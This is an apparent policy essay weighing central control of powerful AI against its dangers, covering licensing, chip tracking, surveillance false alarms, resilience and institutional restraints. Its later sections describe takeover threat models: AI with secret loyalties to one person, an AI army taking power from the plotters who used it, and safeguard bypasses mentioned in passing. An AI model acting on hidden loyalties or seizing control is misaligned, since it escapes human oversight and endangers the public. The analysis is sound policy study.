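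| Licensing | Permission to train or release powerful models | A national regulator | More developers need a licence, and smaller ones are easier to miss |
| Chip tracking under Plan A | Chips, data centres and large training runs | The United States and China together | Small or untracked groups of chips become sufficient |
| Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chips, stolen or published weights, and dangerous uses | Governments and companies | Attackers no longer need smuggled chips or stolen weights |
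| State monopoly | All building and ownership of powerful AI | The state | More people can break the monopoly in secret |

Managed access, in which a developer limits who can use a model, already exists, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It is easy to reverse and affects only one model, but it offers protection at most until similar capabilities become widely available.

Licensing would require a company to get government approval before it trained or released a powerful model. The regulator would need a rule for which models require a licence, and the usual proposal is a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer could reach the same ability after three years with an eighth of the computing. The regulator would then have to cut the threshold to an eighth and supervise many more developers.

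In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give another reason to doubt that licensing suits AI. Good practice can change every year, and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would require government tests of safeguards, but would otherwise rely on liability. If someone used a model to cause great harm, the law would presume that the model's developer was partly responsible. This would give a rich company a strong incentive to be careful, but would work less well on a small developer that couldn't pay for the damage.

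Plan A puts the controls further back in the supply chain. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information about their work and prove that they were running the programs they claimed. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either the United States or China stop them, so neither country would have to trust the other.

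The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. That could be enough for a large training run if someone gathered them in one place, but not if they were scattered among thousands of owners.

Plan A would leave ordinary phones and laptops unregulated at first. Alexander reports that Plan A estimates training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest training run across scattered locations so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips. If production of consumer devices headed towards twice today's level, Plan A would limit production or require redesigned chips that couldn't train AI.

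Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. In return, developers would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with similar computing power could build an equivalent. The plan's backers predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the requirement to publish research. That requirement also conflicts with the rest of the plan, because published research would help people outside the system too, and would speed up the fall in training costs that makes untracked chips dangerous.

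He compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but haven't created a police state. The comparison is fair about freedom but less reassuring about effectiveness, because many people still get these drugs illegally. A medicine regulator can tolerate some of this, but a single leaked AI model could supply every attacker in the world.

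Hendrycks and colleagues want controls on both chips and finished models. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. New firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, could let existing chips detect which country they were in and shut down if smuggled. Developers would guard their models' weights and verify customers who wanted dangerous biological help.

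They aim to stop terrorists rather than rival superpowers. They argue that keeping secrets from the best spy agencies could take years and drive away foreign researchers, and that a terrorist with the weights of a dangerous model is more likely than a rival superpower to use it to make a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Written virology tests aren't enough to determine which models the ban should cover, because a high score doesn't show that a model would help someone in a laboratory. A ban would need a test that measures practical ability more closely.

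The broadest form of central control is a state monopoly, in which only the government may build or own powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose one version, an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that China could see the facility by satellite and would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, with missiles. A monopoly meant to protect people from lone attackers could therefore cause a war between states.

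### The monopoly on force and the case for law

The economist Noah Smith bases his case for state control of AI on the state's monopoly on force. He wrote *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* after Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over military uses of Anthropic's models. He argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect the public if a private militia could defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, he argues, no state could let a company keep full control of it. Although Smith is a friend of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

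Smith's argument supports state authority over AI more clearly than state ownership. Private companies build fighter aircraft and run nuclear power stations, and the government keeps its monopoly by deciding what they may do. Weber's definition allows for this, so a strict licensing system could satisfy Smith's principle. His argument also depends on a forecast, because he accepts that AI cannot yet defeat an army.

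Smith then turns from companies to individuals, imagining an angry teenager who bypasses a model's safeguards and has an AI agent arrange a biological attack. He compares AI to cars, which can kill a crowd but are too useful to restrict as tightly as guns. He suspects that governments haven't regulated AI agents as weapons mainly because nobody has yet used one in a terrible attack, just as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 11.

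The teenager's plan works only if a laboratory makes the pathogen without noticing what it is. Screening is meant to prevent this, so the example supports checking laboratories and suppliers as much as it supports restricting AI. It would support central control if those checks failed.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky addresses a different danger, a superintelligent AI that kills everyone. He wants a treaty that would put all the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He thinks they should make this clear beforehand, so that nobody starts a war through misunderstanding.

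He argues that who should regulate a product depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only customers who know the danger, it's their own business. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can make the rules. A product that can kill people on the other side of the world needs an international agreement. A contagious disease can do that too, as a superintelligence could, so this part of the argument also applies to malicious individuals.

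Yudkowsky's demand for complete coverage applies less well to lone attackers. He writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because the remaining researchers would still build the fatal machine. But a restriction that keeps a dangerous model from half the people who would misuse it may prevent about half the attacks. Partial control is therefore more useful against individuals than against superintelligence, unless a single attack would be enough to destroy civilisation.

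### Why software is harder to contain than uranium

Both sets of proposals draw on the example of nuclear weapons, and the usual reply is that software is much harder to contain. Nuclear material stays scarce even when many people understand the physics. But someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Whoever has the copy can then make as many more as they like.

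This objection is strong against controlling models that people have already published, but weaker against controlling the chips used to train new ones. Few companies can make advanced chips, inspectors can count the chips, and satellites can spot large data centres. Engineers can also build locks into chips, which they can't do with uranium.

However, the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That shows why the best models need the most chips, but not that matching an older model will always take as many chips as it first did.

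Alexander puts the training cost of recent open-weight models at more than $100 million and says the price of computing falls by 30% a year. If better methods also halved the computing needed each year, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall by 65% a year. A $100 million model would cost $1 million after about four and a half years and $10,000 after about nine. Without better methods, reaching $1 million would take about thirteen years.

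If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, Plan A's estimate for consumer devices would also become too high. After ten years, training an equally capable model would take 0.01% or less of the world's phones and computers, rather than 5% to 10%. That is several hundred thousand devices, and criminals have hijacked networks of that size before. Slow connections between the devices would still make training difficult.

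Most people who propose chip controls accept that the controls won't last. Plan A assumes that untrackable computing will become feasible in about ten years, and that the technology for checking compliance will take one to two years to develop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. It presents the agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but predicts that advances in AI will weaken it.

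A delay of years would still be valuable, because ten years could let governments finish slow defences such as cleaner air in buildings. A few extra months would do little for them. The case for chip control is therefore much stronger if governments use the time to build defences. If they don't, they will face the same attackers later, when AI is cheaper and more chips are in circulation.

### What governments could do in late 2026

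No government had anything close to Plan A in late 2026, but several could already restrict chips or particular models. The United States had the most influence because its companies designed the leading chips and built many of the leading models.

American rules on models were mostly voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Alexander describes what may be the same episode as a temporary ban on Fable, which the government lifted once Anthropic promised more safeguards. Neither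 account gives the legal details, but if both are broadly right, the government could stop an American company from releasing a model even without a licensing law.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the arrangement as already a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping the standard secret may let officials act quickly, but it also prevents developers from planning for it and voters from judging it.

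In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill to override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. No such proposal had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists compulsory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence among the ideas for the next Congress, but warns that divided government makes any new law uncertain.

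Some states had gone further. Tam writes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws make developers more open about risks, which would help a future regulator, but they do not require developers to get permission.

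The US government had firmer control over chip exports, though its policy kept changing. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which it had normally refused (Kozlowskyj, *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, 2026). Alexander says the new rules also required sellers to verify their customers and their customers' customers, certify the physical security around the chips and have an outside laboratory test them. He considers these rules a substantial part of what Plan A calls for. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a broader planned rule on worldwide access to AI chips (Reuters, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, 2026).

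Enforcement was a weak point of export controls on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2025 that a company in Singapore might buy chips legally and then divert them to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of Congress responded to these and other concerns by pushing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

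The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, fine their developers and, in serious cases, order a model off the market. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. China makes companies register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them, and it has proposed a ban on exporting hacking tools.

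All these powers work best on companies with offices, bank accounts and large data centres. A regulator can order such a company to withdraw a model from sale, but the police would have to find out who had copies on private computers before they could remove them.

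## The dangers of central control and how they might be limited

A government with the power to take dangerous AI away from criminals could misuse that AI itself. Central control makes people safer only if the controller is less dangerous than the attackers. Amodei warns about individuals with AI, but he thinks people should probably worry substantially more about larger, established organisations using it to seize power.

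### Four ways a controller could fail

An authority over AI could abuse its power, come to serve a private interest, make one error that affects everyone, or become impossible to remove.

Surveillance powers that grow in response to terrorism can be abused. States survived the terrorist bombings that followed the invention of dynamite, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the attacks spurred the growth of FBI surveillance. J. Edgar Hoover, who led the bureau for 48 years, later had his agents wiretap and harass political activists, including Martin Luther King.

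Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it should be policing. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some American offshore drilling inspectors accepted gifts from oil companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards for DNA screening help prevent capture. A rule that applies to every supplier leaves officials less room for favours, but a large company can still lobby for a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. An AI regulator would face the same pressure from a few very rich developers.

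Central control can also make a single mistake affect many more people. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If a government allowed only one AI model for an important job, a flaw in that model could put everyone who relied on it at risk.

Having many regulators doesn't always help, however. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous open-weight model. With ten regulators, if approval from any one is enough, the chance that the model is released rises from 5% to about 40%. Central control makes this kind of error rarer but makes other errors more widespread.

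The danger from all these failures depends on whether anyone can remove the controller. Suppose a good controller has a 1% chance each year of turning bad. If nobody can remove a bad one, the chance of living under one after 50 years is 39%. If voters or courts replace a bad controller after four years on average, the chance at any given time is about 4%.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

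Rulers who break the law have always needed other people's help. In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out. The legislators voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

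Amodei argues that the need for human helpers limits how repressive a dictatorship can be, because most people will refuse to do some things. He thinks AI could remove that limit. He imagines drones that follow every citizen, surveillance that lists everyone who disagrees with the government, personalised propaganda from a chatbot that someone has used for years, and expert strategic advice for the ruler. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

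If an unlawful order needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing or blocking it, the order has less than a 1% chance of going ahead. If AI reduces the number needed to five, that chance rises to about 95%. In reality, one soldier's refusal may encourage others to refuse, but only if there are other people involved who can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how such a seizure of power might happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him personally. Somebody could secretly train an AI to obey them, then wait for an army or government to adopt it. Or a small group could have sole access to the AI that is best at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

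Central control of AI would make that last danger worse, because its purpose is to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It might reduce the danger of secret loyalties if inspectors examined every important model, but it would also give a disloyal inspector access to all of them.

Davidson's interview with Filan (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) starts with coups that don't involve AI. In these, plotters have to convince enough soldiers and officials that the coup will succeed, so they usually try to control television stations and public buildings early. Plotters with an obedient AI army would have far fewer people to convince.

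But they would have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to take that power for itself, if its goals differed from theirs. They couldn't easily use human soldiers to keep it in check, because they would have chosen AI to avoid depending on humans.

Even in democracies, the law may protect people less than they expect. Amodei thinks the American constitution probably wouldn't stop the government from recording every conversation in a public place. In the past nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were loyal. He wants new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to guard against this.

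Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential user of such tools, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies like his own. His ranking suits his commercial interests fairly well, since he wants to deny China the chips that his Chinese competitors need. But China already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, so he has evidence for putting it first.

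He also doubts that a balance of power between countries would be enough. If several governments had equally good AI, they might deter each other from invasion while repressing their own people. This is a problem for Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly control AI chips. Each country could stop the other from cheating but would have little reason to protect the other's citizens.

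So far this danger is mostly a forecast. No government can run an army, or even a data centre, without human workers, who could still refuse to cooperate. But a ruler who depends on a few thousand technicians can pay them well and watch them closely, which is much harder with a million soldiers and civil servants.

### Eight million false alarms

An authority that used AI to look for attackers would also accuse innocent people by mistake. Bostrom's guess of one potential attacker in a million implies about 8,000 in a world of 8 billion people. A monitoring system that detected 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would find 7,920 potential attackers and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a potential attacker.

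This is the base rate fallacy, in which people judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it looks for is. Let b be the share of people who are plotters, d the share of plotters the system detects, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

With b at one in a million, f would have to fall to about one in a million before half the alarms were real.

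In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, Schneier (2006) applied similar reasoning to events rather than people. He assumed that Americans produce a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year, and that ten of these are signs of real plots. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent events would give the police 27 million false leads a day. If it wrongly flagged only one in a million, they would still get 2,750 a day.

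Readers of Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) objected that a list can be useful even if most of the names on it are wrong. One reader thought 3 million false alarms would be a problem but 30,000 might be manageable. The objection is fair, since police often start with a long list of suspects. In the worldwide example, the system narrows 8 billion people to 8 million. Investigating each of them for ten hours would take about 44,000 people working for a year, and the world could afford to pay them.

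However, the system would have to check people repeatedly. If it checked everyone once a week and made fresh mistakes each time, it would produce about 416 million false alarms a year. Governments might also act on an alarm without investigating it properly, especially if they feared that a single missed plotter could kill millions.

A second check helps if it is independent of the first. If it had the same accuracy, about 7,800 plotters and 8,000 innocent people would still be flagged, so about half the alarms would be real. But a novelist or scientist researching a plague could look suspicious both times. The assumed 99% detection rate is also doubtful, because developers have very few real plotters to test the system on.

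The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gave high priority to detecting attacks before they happen, provided that the system was accountable and protected privacy. But it concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008).

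Early experience supported this doubt. Schneier's *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* cites a New York Times report that American eavesdropping computers produced thousands of tips a month, all false alarms. Modern AI understands messages far better than those computers did, so its false-alarm rate could be much lower. But the rate would have to be extraordinarily low for monitoring the whole population to be useful.

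Narrower monitoring changes the result because it covers a group in which attackers are less rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800,000 people order synthetic DNA in a year and eight of them are planning an attack. Attackers would then be ten times as common among these customers as in the whole population.

| Who is monitored | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
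|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 1 in 1,000 | 7,920 | 8 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion people | 1 in 1 million | 7,920 | 8,000 | About half |
| 800,000 DNA customers | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 800 | About 1 in 100 |
| 800,000 DNA customers | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 80 | About 1 in 11 |

The false-alarm rate may also be lower for DNA orders, because a screener looks for particular dangerous sequences instead of guessing what someone intends. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order reveals what the customer wants and who they are. A supplier can settle most false alarms by asking about the customer's work. In June 2025, a supplier flagged an order from NIST, the American standards agency, because it contained genetic material from a dangerous virus. NIST wanted the material for a legitimate project on detecting disease, and had to go through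 extra customer checks.

These checks still cost money. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that typical screening produces many false positives, which people have to review. The American Enterprise Institute says that screening software is generally fairly cheap but that reviewers usually need to be highly skilled. AI could reduce the cost by gathering information about a customer for a person to judge.

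DNA screening can't stop an attacker who uses drones or hacking. Governments would need a separate check for each kind of attack, and officials could turn these narrow systems into a broad one by combining their records. But screening orders intrudes less on privacy than reading private messages, because scientists expect some questions about what they order and people don't expect a government to read their messages.

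### Resilience or nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on making society harder to harm. They treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, including by preparing before an attack and limiting the damage afterwards.

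They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press.
- Building up knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research and hiring technical staff in government.
- Measures that help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
- Measures that spread power, such as open models and several competing regulators.

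They recommend the last group more cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations can get powerful AI. They argue that it can't last, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. To keep it working, governments would need ever harsher powers, and a single leaked model could still defeat it. More businesses would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect many of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many people used Windows. And only researchers at a few companies would have enough access to study the best models for safety problems.

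In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on a predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

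They are open to some restrictions. They consider controls on chip exports modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders more time. But they expect limits on access to gain a few months at most, and they ask supporters of stronger measures to say in advance where they would stop. One warning they cite is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became essential for online banking and shopping.

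The case against central control is strongest on hacking, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers to repair their own software. Critics of central control note that for decades programs have found flaws faster than people could, and that defenders learned to use those programs. They admit that the early years were painful and that AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

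*AI as Normal Technology* argues, less convincingly, that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, also work against attackers who use AI. These kinds of defence may well work, but perhaps not well enough. A screening system that misses one dangerous order in ten might be tolerable if somebody tries once in a decade, but not if somebody tries every month.

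The main objection to resilience is that some attacks may be too terrible to recover from. Even if good preparation cut the deaths from an engineered pandemic by 90%, from 100 million to 10 million, few people would accept a policy under which they could expect such a pandemic every decade. In biology, Amodei supports better vaccines and cleaner air, but for similar reasons he thinks preventing attacks will have to be the main protection until defences improve.

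This objection applies more to recovery than to resilience as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better DNA screening, records of who has dangerous materials, and experts who test these barriers for gaps, all of which would help prevent attacks. They and Amodei disagree mostly about whether such barriers will be enough without restrictions on AI itself.

Restrictions on AI can only postpone an intolerable attack unless they last or governments use the delay to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will prefer restrictions because one president can order them, while resilience requires money and cooperation from many agencies. They argue a breakthrough that made training cheap would then do even more damage, because nobody would have built the other defences.

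### Whether concentrated power could still be safer

Some people accept these dangers and still favour concentrated power. They argue that if a weapon that strongly favours attack becomes cheap and there is no defence against it, somebody will eventually use it. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few governments, but they become unreliable as more people have the weapon. If each owner has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is about 0.9% with nine owners and nearly 100% with 9,000.

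They conclude that an authority must act while powerful AI is still expensive and few others have it. The authority would let people use AI for medicine, business and education, but block anything that could produce such weapons. They add that even rather selfish rulers might treat people well, because advanced AI could let them be generous while giving up very little. If world output grew a hundredfold and the rulers gave away only 1% of it, the public would receive as much as the whole world produces now.

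The argument is partly sound. If anyone could destroy civilisation from home, freedom to own the weapon would soon be worth very little, and a bad government might be easier to survive than a catastrophe that killed most people. The proponents are also right that control becomes more intrusive as AI gets cheaper.

Under central control, people would depend entirely on their rulers' goodwill. Rulers currently have some reason to please citizens, whose work and taxes they need. Many governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and have found it easier to ignore them. AI could have the same effect everywhere. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they are already in place. Nobody knows whether they could survive if the government also no longer needed human soldiers.

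The authority would also hold the weapons it denied to everyone else. Its leaders might be far less likely to use them than a random member of the public, but they would be much better organised and nobody could stop them. If two governments shared control, a quarrel between them could do more damage than any lone attacker.

The argument also depends on there being no narrower measure that would work, but one might work against a pathogen whose DNA an attacker has to order from a supplier.

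The two dangers may also not be equally reversible. Survivors of a pandemic could rebuild and improve their defences, but a government with complete surveillance and an obedient AI army might last for generations because nobody could organise against it. People who think tyranny would be both likely and permanent should therefore accept a fairly high risk from attackers, while those who expect a single attack to end civilisation should accept more control. Existing evidence does not show which view is right.

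### Which restraints have worked elsewhere

People have restrained powerful institutions before, so there is some evidence about how to limit an authority over AI.

**Divided authority** means that no one person or body can act alone. It worked in South Korea because the legislature could overrule the president and enough soldiers let it meet. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee military AI. Division protects people only if the parts are independent. If two bodies each have a 5% chance of approving an abuse, the chance that both approve it is 0.25% if they decide independently, but could be close to 5% if the same party controls both. Division also causes delay and can block justified actions. If each body independently blocks 5% of these actions, together they block almost 10%. Vetoes have often stopped the United Nations Security Council from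 acting.

**Narrow mandates** limit what an authority may do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect chemicals but has no army and no general power over its members. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, has a more mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared sites, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. An inspection agency with little power is unlikely to become tyrannical, but it may fail to stop a determined government.

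A mandate can also grow without the public noticing. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the American government demand records relevant to terrorism investigations. Officials used this power to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, with the approval of a court that met in secret.

**Independent audit** helped end that programme, but only after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked its existence in 2013. A federal privacy board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board, leaving too few for it to act. Auditors of an AI authority would need access to its secrets and protection from dismissal by the people they audit.

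**Expiry dates** force an authority to justify itself again. For about three centuries, the Roman republic limited its emergency dictators to six months in office. The custom failed when Sulla and later Caesar had armies that nobody could resist. The limit on FBI directors has lasted better. Congress capped their terms at ten years after J. Edgar Hoover's long rule, and has extended a term only once, by two years. For AI, a government could require a new vote every few years or build chips that stop accepting the authority's commands after a certain date. Nobody has tried such a chip lock on this scale, and an authority that controlled the factories might be able to remove it.

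**Private verification** lets an inspector check one fact without learning much else. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. DNA screeners can already use encryption to check for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of a customer's order. Similar methods might prove that a data centre was running only permitted programs without revealing its customers' data, but they are untested for large AI training runs.

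Encryption can also hide misconduct by the authority. If customers can't see the list of dangerous sequences, they can't tell whether officials have added harmless ones to hinder a company the officials dislike. A system that searched private messages would be much more dangerous, because officials could secretly switch it from looking for weapons to looking for political opinions. An independent auditor would therefore have to check the list and every change to it.

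| Restraint | Evidence from other institutions | State of the evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Has stopped abuses, but can cause deadlock | Joint American and Chinese control is untested |
| Narrow mandate | Worked well for declared chemical weapons, less well for hidden nuclear programmes | Most realistic for DNA orders and large data centres |
| Independent audit | Has exposed failures, but leaders can dismiss auditors | No auditor has supervised a global AI authority |
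| Expiry date | Works while others can enforce it | Built-in limits on chips are untested |
| Private verification | Used in arms control and DNA screening | Untested for large training runs |

Developers could also train military and government models to refuse unlawful orders, as the KGB officers did in 1991. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with checking the models for secret loyalties. But an AI that refuses too readily could fail in a legitimate emergency, and a ruler who controls its training could remove the refusal. Several institutions would therefore have to approve any retraining, and they would need a reliable way to check that the model in use was the one they had approved.
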